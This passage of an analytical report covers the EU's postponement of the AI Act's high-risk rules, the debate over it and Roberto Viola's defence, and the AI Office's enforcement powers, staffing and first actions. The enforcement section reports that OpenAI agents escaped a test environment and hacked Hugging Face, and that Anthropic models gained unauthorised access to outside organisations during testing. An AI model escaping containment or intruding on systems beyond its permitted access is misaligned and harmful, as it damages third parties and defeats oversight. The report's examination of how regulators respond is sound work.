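The exemption strengthens the complaint about weaker protection. Gianclaudio Malgieri, a law professor at Leiden, criticised the Omnibus for delaying safeguards and for "grandfathering" many existing systems (Leiden University, 2025). The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026) urged legislators not to slow down the rules for high-risk systems. More than 130 civil society groups and trade unions opposed any reopening of the AI Act or the EU's privacy laws and warned of the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*.

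That last warning covers the Commission's whole November 2025 package, including changes to data protection law, so it is not a judgement of the delay alone. The high-risk rules had not yet started to apply, so people lost protection that the EU had promised them for August 2026 rather than protection they already had. For systems launched in the meantime, that loss may be permanent.

Critics also objected that the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment, although it had estimated what companies would save. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, the Commission also planned a "digital fitness check" of the cumulative effect of the EU's digital rules, but only for early 2027. That was too late to inform the decision on the delay. An assessment of the delay would have had to cover how many systems would come onto the market before December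 2027, what they would be used for and how many people they would affect. Without that information, it is hard to say whether the legislators kept their promise not to reduce protection. The Commission could reply that it was short of time because the rules were due in under nine months, but it was short of time partly because it had waited so long to admit that the standards would be late.

A third objection is that the package mainly helps large American companies. The MEP Brando Benifei warned that some of the changes could be "a huge favour to big tech", as quoted in European Newsroom's *Simplification or setback*. In January 2026, the campaigners who had investigated the Code published a comparison of the Commission's proposals with large technology companies' lobbying positions. They concluded that the companies had shaped the package "article by article" (Corporate Europe Observatory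 and LobbyControl, 2026). A Commission spokesperson, rather than Viola, replied that the Omnibus was the result of a "comprehensive, transparent process", according to Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure as Big Tech Lobbying Targets GDPR*.

Such a comparison can show that the Commission and the companies wanted similar things, but not that the companies influenced the Commission. The delay in particular has other explanations. Two governments had asked for it, and European start-ups had complained that the late standards would leave them too little time. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms and wants Europe to rely less on imported digital services, called the package "a step forward" in *Digital Omnibus*. Transparency International EU singles out Meta's campaign, but mainly over data protection.

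Large companies gain from the delay, whoever asked for it. They get the same extra time as everyone else, and the exemption favours companies that already have a product on the market. A start-up that launches a recruitment tool in 2028 will have to meet requirements that don't apply to an established competitor's older tool.

Industry thought the package did too little. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed it as a first step but called it "largely an administrative clean-up" in *Digital omnibus* (2026). In July, Stan reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) that companies found the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had only bought itself more time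 (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). She has a point about the recruitment tool, because a provider that does fall under the rules in December 2027 will still have most of the original duties.

Tech Policy Press' *What the European Commission and Civil Society Both Get Wrong* takes a position between these camps. It describes the changes as mostly practical and argues that the EU has a bigger problem that rewriting the AI Act would not fix. The EU lacks a real single market for digital companies, which makes it hard for a start-up in one country to raise money in another.

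### Viola's defence

Viola defended the package in an interview with The Parliament magazine, published on 7 May 2026 as Puggioni's *Q&A* (2026). Puggioni suggested that such packages might create more uncertainty than they remove. Viola answered that their purpose was to "reduce uncertainty and cut red tape", and that the Commission would make sure this remained the case in the negotiations. He said "unclear interpretations by different authorities" troubled companies more than the cost of compliance did.

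He also presented the AI Omnibus as help for smaller companies. He called its extension of regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing to AI built into products "crucial". A sandbox lets a company develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Sandboxes support his claim better than the delay does, because a small firm without a legal department can use one to get advice on what the Act requires of its product. The adopted law also gives smaller firms priority access to the AI Office's sandbox.

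In the interview, Viola is quoted as saying that the AI Omnibus would "[shorten] the application timeline", but for high-risk systems it lengthened it. The brackets show that the magazine supplied the word, so the mistake may not be his.

The savings figure Viola gave is not an estimate of what the high-risk delay saves. After describing a single system for companies to report information, he said that "this could save businesses €5 billion by 2029". Puggioni's introduction attributes the saving more generally to harmonising rules and lowering administrative burdens. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives "up to" €5 billion in administrative costs for the measures in the package, and counts the European Business Wallets, a digital identity for companies, separately. The figure therefore applies to the package rather than to the reporting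 system alone, though editing of the interview may have changed what "this" referred to. It also does not include any harm to the people whom the postponed rules were meant to protect.

In the interview, Viola did not discuss the exemption for existing systems or what the delay would mean for someone treated unfairly by an AI system. The interview was about investment, so nobody asked him about either.

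### Did the delay make the law clearer?

If Viola is right that companies mostly worry about interpretation, postponing the rules doesn't by itself solve their problem. A recruitment company that did not know in July 2026 what "appropriate" accuracy meant did not learn it when the deadline moved. The delay helps only if the Commission, the standards bodies and the member states use the time to clarify what the rules require.

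The proposed delay added to the uncertainty for several months. From November 2025 until the following summer, companies had to plan for a deadline that was still law but that the Commission wanted to change. Heiko Willems, who wrote an opinion on the package for the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, urged legislators to finish quickly so that companies would have clarity before August. The outcome was fairly predictable after the agreement in May, but a careful company would already have paid for much of its preparation by then. Companies that had ignored the deadline were better off, and they may be tempted to ignore the next one.

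The fixed dates are an improvement on the Commission's proposal because companies can now plan. But they also bring back the original danger, since the rules will apply even if the remaining standards are late again. The legislators wrote in the preamble that the Commission should have the necessary support in place "in due time", but they did not make the start date depend on it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III rules start, to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. National authorities will still supervise most high-risk systems, and they may disagree about particular cases even when the standards are complete.

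Some delay was still reasonable. In August 2026, companies had no harmonised standard with legal effect and no final guidance on which systems were covered, and many countries had been slow to appoint the authorities that would answer questions. Enforcing the rules then would have punished companies partly for the failures of public bodies. Start-ups would have found it harder than large firms to pay lawyers to work out what the rules required, so Viola's concern for smaller companies is fair.

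The exemption is much harder to defend on these grounds. Missing standards justify giving a company more time, but not excusing it permanently once the standards exist. The legislators could have required tools launched during the delay to comply by some later date. They did this elsewhere in the same law for AI that generates text, images, audio or video. If a system was on the market before 2 August 2026, its provider had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial.

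The delay also fits poorly with what Viola told Armangau in 2024, that the priority should be enforcing existing rules. He could reply that the high-risk rules did not yet apply, so there was nothing to enforce. That is consistent if the delay leads to rules that companies can follow and authorities enforce from December 2027. But when he gave that interview, the first deadline for the standards was only seven months away, and his department was better placed than almost anyone to see that they would be late.

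## Can the AI Office enforce the rules?

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. Until then the AI Office could only ask providers to cooperate. It can now compel them, but using that power requires enough people who understand the models.

### What the Office can do

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Office would normally use one after another. It can require a provider to hand over material such as technical documentation and reports on its models. If that is not enough, or if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, take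 the model off the market. A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

Article 101 of the Act limits fines for these providers to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a provider that withholds documents or refuses access to a model. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. The 7% limit given in some press reports, such as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, applies instead to practices the Act bans.

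The AI Omnibus also put the Office in charge of AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and of AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, as the Commission had proposed. ChatGPT seems to meet both conditions, because OpenAI trains its own models and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. National authorities keep some cases, including those involving border control authorities and financial institutions, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The Omnibus also lets the Office carry out on-site inspections and impose periodic penalty payments, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

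The Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblower reports, and complaints from businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Reading these submissions adds to the Office's already heavy workload.

### How many people do the work

In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that number. Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the Act, counted around 85 staff in December 2024 and called for more in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It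 missed that target too, since a Commission official put the total at only 145 in July 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

These totals overstate the Office's capacity for enforcement because they include staff in units for subjects such as robotics, health and innovation policy. Only about 30 of Voss's 85 worked specifically on implementing the Act. In July 2026 the regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit had 72 people between them, 34 in the first and 38 in the second. Voss had wanted the two units to have more than 200 by the end of 2025.

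Voss took the figure of 200 from Virkkunen's promise to give 200 staff to the team enforcing the EU's law on online platforms, not from a calculation of the AI Office's workload. He asked for the same ambition on AI. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That figure is lower and its deadline is later, but it is still more than twice the number of staff the two units had when enforcement began.

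Critics often compare the Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. In August 2025, the institute had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical, and the AI Office had about half that total. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations that Transformer cites.

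The comparison is embarrassing for the Commission, since the UK has no equivalent law to enforce, but it is a poor guide to how many people the Office needs. The institute has to study models without any legal power over the companies, whereas the Office can make providers supply evidence and can appoint outside experts to test a model. But the Office also has to handle complaints and build cases that would survive in court, which the institute does not.

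### Why hiring was slow

The Office advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. That is decent pay for an academic, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from the private sector. The UK institute has been able to pay more than typical civil service salaries.

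Hiring also took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Commission staff must be EU citizens, which rules out many specialists. Baneth thought there was also political pressure to balance nationalities, though probably no fixed rule. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said the pool of European AI talent was very small, and that many in it preferred the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. The UK institute can consider applicants of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office staff left for it in 2025.

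Viola can't change the EU's pay scales or its citizenship rule, but he probably has more influence over how quickly his department fills senior posts, and its record on that is poor. In autumn 2025 the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, though applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. The Commission did not announce that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as adviser until summer 2026, as enforcement began. It is unclear whether the safety unit now has a permanent head.

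The 38 extra staff reported that summer had not yet been hired. Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed the posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* likewise says that the Commission expected about 40 contract posts in the two units to become available during 2027. McNeil's report for the Associated Press, published a day after Soares', described the 38 as a new team that would begin monitoring AI companies. De Biase's *L'AI Office si rafforza* (2026) reports that by late August the Commission was advertising for technical, legal and operational staff.

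If the Commission fills all these posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people, a big improvement but still little more than half of what Voss wanted for 2025. The Commission said it needed the posts for "the new enforcement tasks", and the financial statement in its Omnibus proposal linked new resources to the Office's supervision of AI systems. So some of the new staff may do work that the Office did not have when Voss made his estimate.

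### Viola's replies

At an industry conference in February 2024, when the Office was planned to have about 100 staff, Viola explained why the Commission had offered to house it. He said it would work alongside the department's supercomputing branch and the teams enforcing the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets, which had "plenty of experts in algorithms". He said one office should handle both oversight and support for innovation because of the need "to always look at the two sides of the coin", as Greenacre (2024) reported in *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules*.

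This argument was reasonable, because an office that would struggle to hire could borrow expertise from colleagues. That should help in cases like ChatGPT, where both the platform law and the AI Act apply. But according to Uuk's newsletter, Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface was still recommending in autumn 2026 that the platform team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments, so putting them in the same department had apparently not been enough. Some experts want a separate agency, which might be more independent but would probably have much the same trouble hiring, because EU agencies generally follow the same staff rules.

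Asked about recruitment in September 2024, Viola told Armangau that there had been hundreds of applications, including some from people in the private sector, and that young professionals were especially keen. Armangau had asked about both the platform team and the AI Office, so it is unclear how many applicants wanted to work on AI.

A large number of applicants does not show that the Office hired the specialists it needed in time. Three months later it had about 30 people working specifically on the Act, and a year later two of its most important technical posts were empty. Viola was right that good people were interested, though. The Office recruited 27 technology specialists through two rounds of hiring in 2024, and its safety unit attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK institute. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that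 Virkkunen told an MEP in 2026 that the unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds. The Office seems to have too few such people and to have hired them late.

Viola was less optimistic about access to models. While the Office was still taking shape, he said it faced challenges in getting developers to share them, according to MLex's *EU's AI office taking shape but it faces challenges*. Companies could then choose whom to give access. In 2026, for example, Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Since August 2026, providers have risked a fine if they refuse the Office access for an evaluation, which resolves much of the difficulty Viola described. The Office still needs people who can test the models.

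He does not appear to have discussed the Office's staffing publicly since then. His June 2026 interview for Sky TG24's *Il futuro tech dell'Europa* was about European competitiveness, including chips, quantum technology and energy. Virkkunen and unnamed Commission officials have given the more recent figures.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The first test of the AI Office came a few days before it could enforce the rules. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On 31 July Commission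 officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

Since 2025 the AI Office has held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient. This suits a small office, because a company that explains its own safety measures saves the staff a lot of work, but it also makes the Office dependent on what the company decides to tell it.

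The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said they mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation.

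On 14 October Virkkunen said in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not name any companies, but the same day Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. If so, the Office used its powers when cooperation with two of the most important AI companies fell short, which critics had doubted it would do.

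The Act may not cover the intrusions. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts such testing out of the Office's reach. But according to the European Commission, a provider has to report a model in the most advanced category while still working on it, so at least one duty starts before release. Stan (2026) also reports, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already on the market. More staff would help the Office investigate but could not settle whether the Act applies, which may need a court ruling or a change in the law.

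Voss was still dissatisfied after the intrusions, saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's newsletter. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate its few staff on the providers of the most capable models. Questioning more than 30 companies at once spreads the staff more thinly, though the extra questions for the riskiest models partly meet her request.

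As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider under these rules or ordered a model off the market, but four months is a short time to do either. The EU's platform law began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph. The team enforcing that law was also larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases.

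Besides staffing, political pressure from the United States could hold the Commission back. Shortly before the AI Office gained its powers, the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the EU's digital markets law. Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke the same reaction, and the commissioners, not Viola, would decide whether to impose one.
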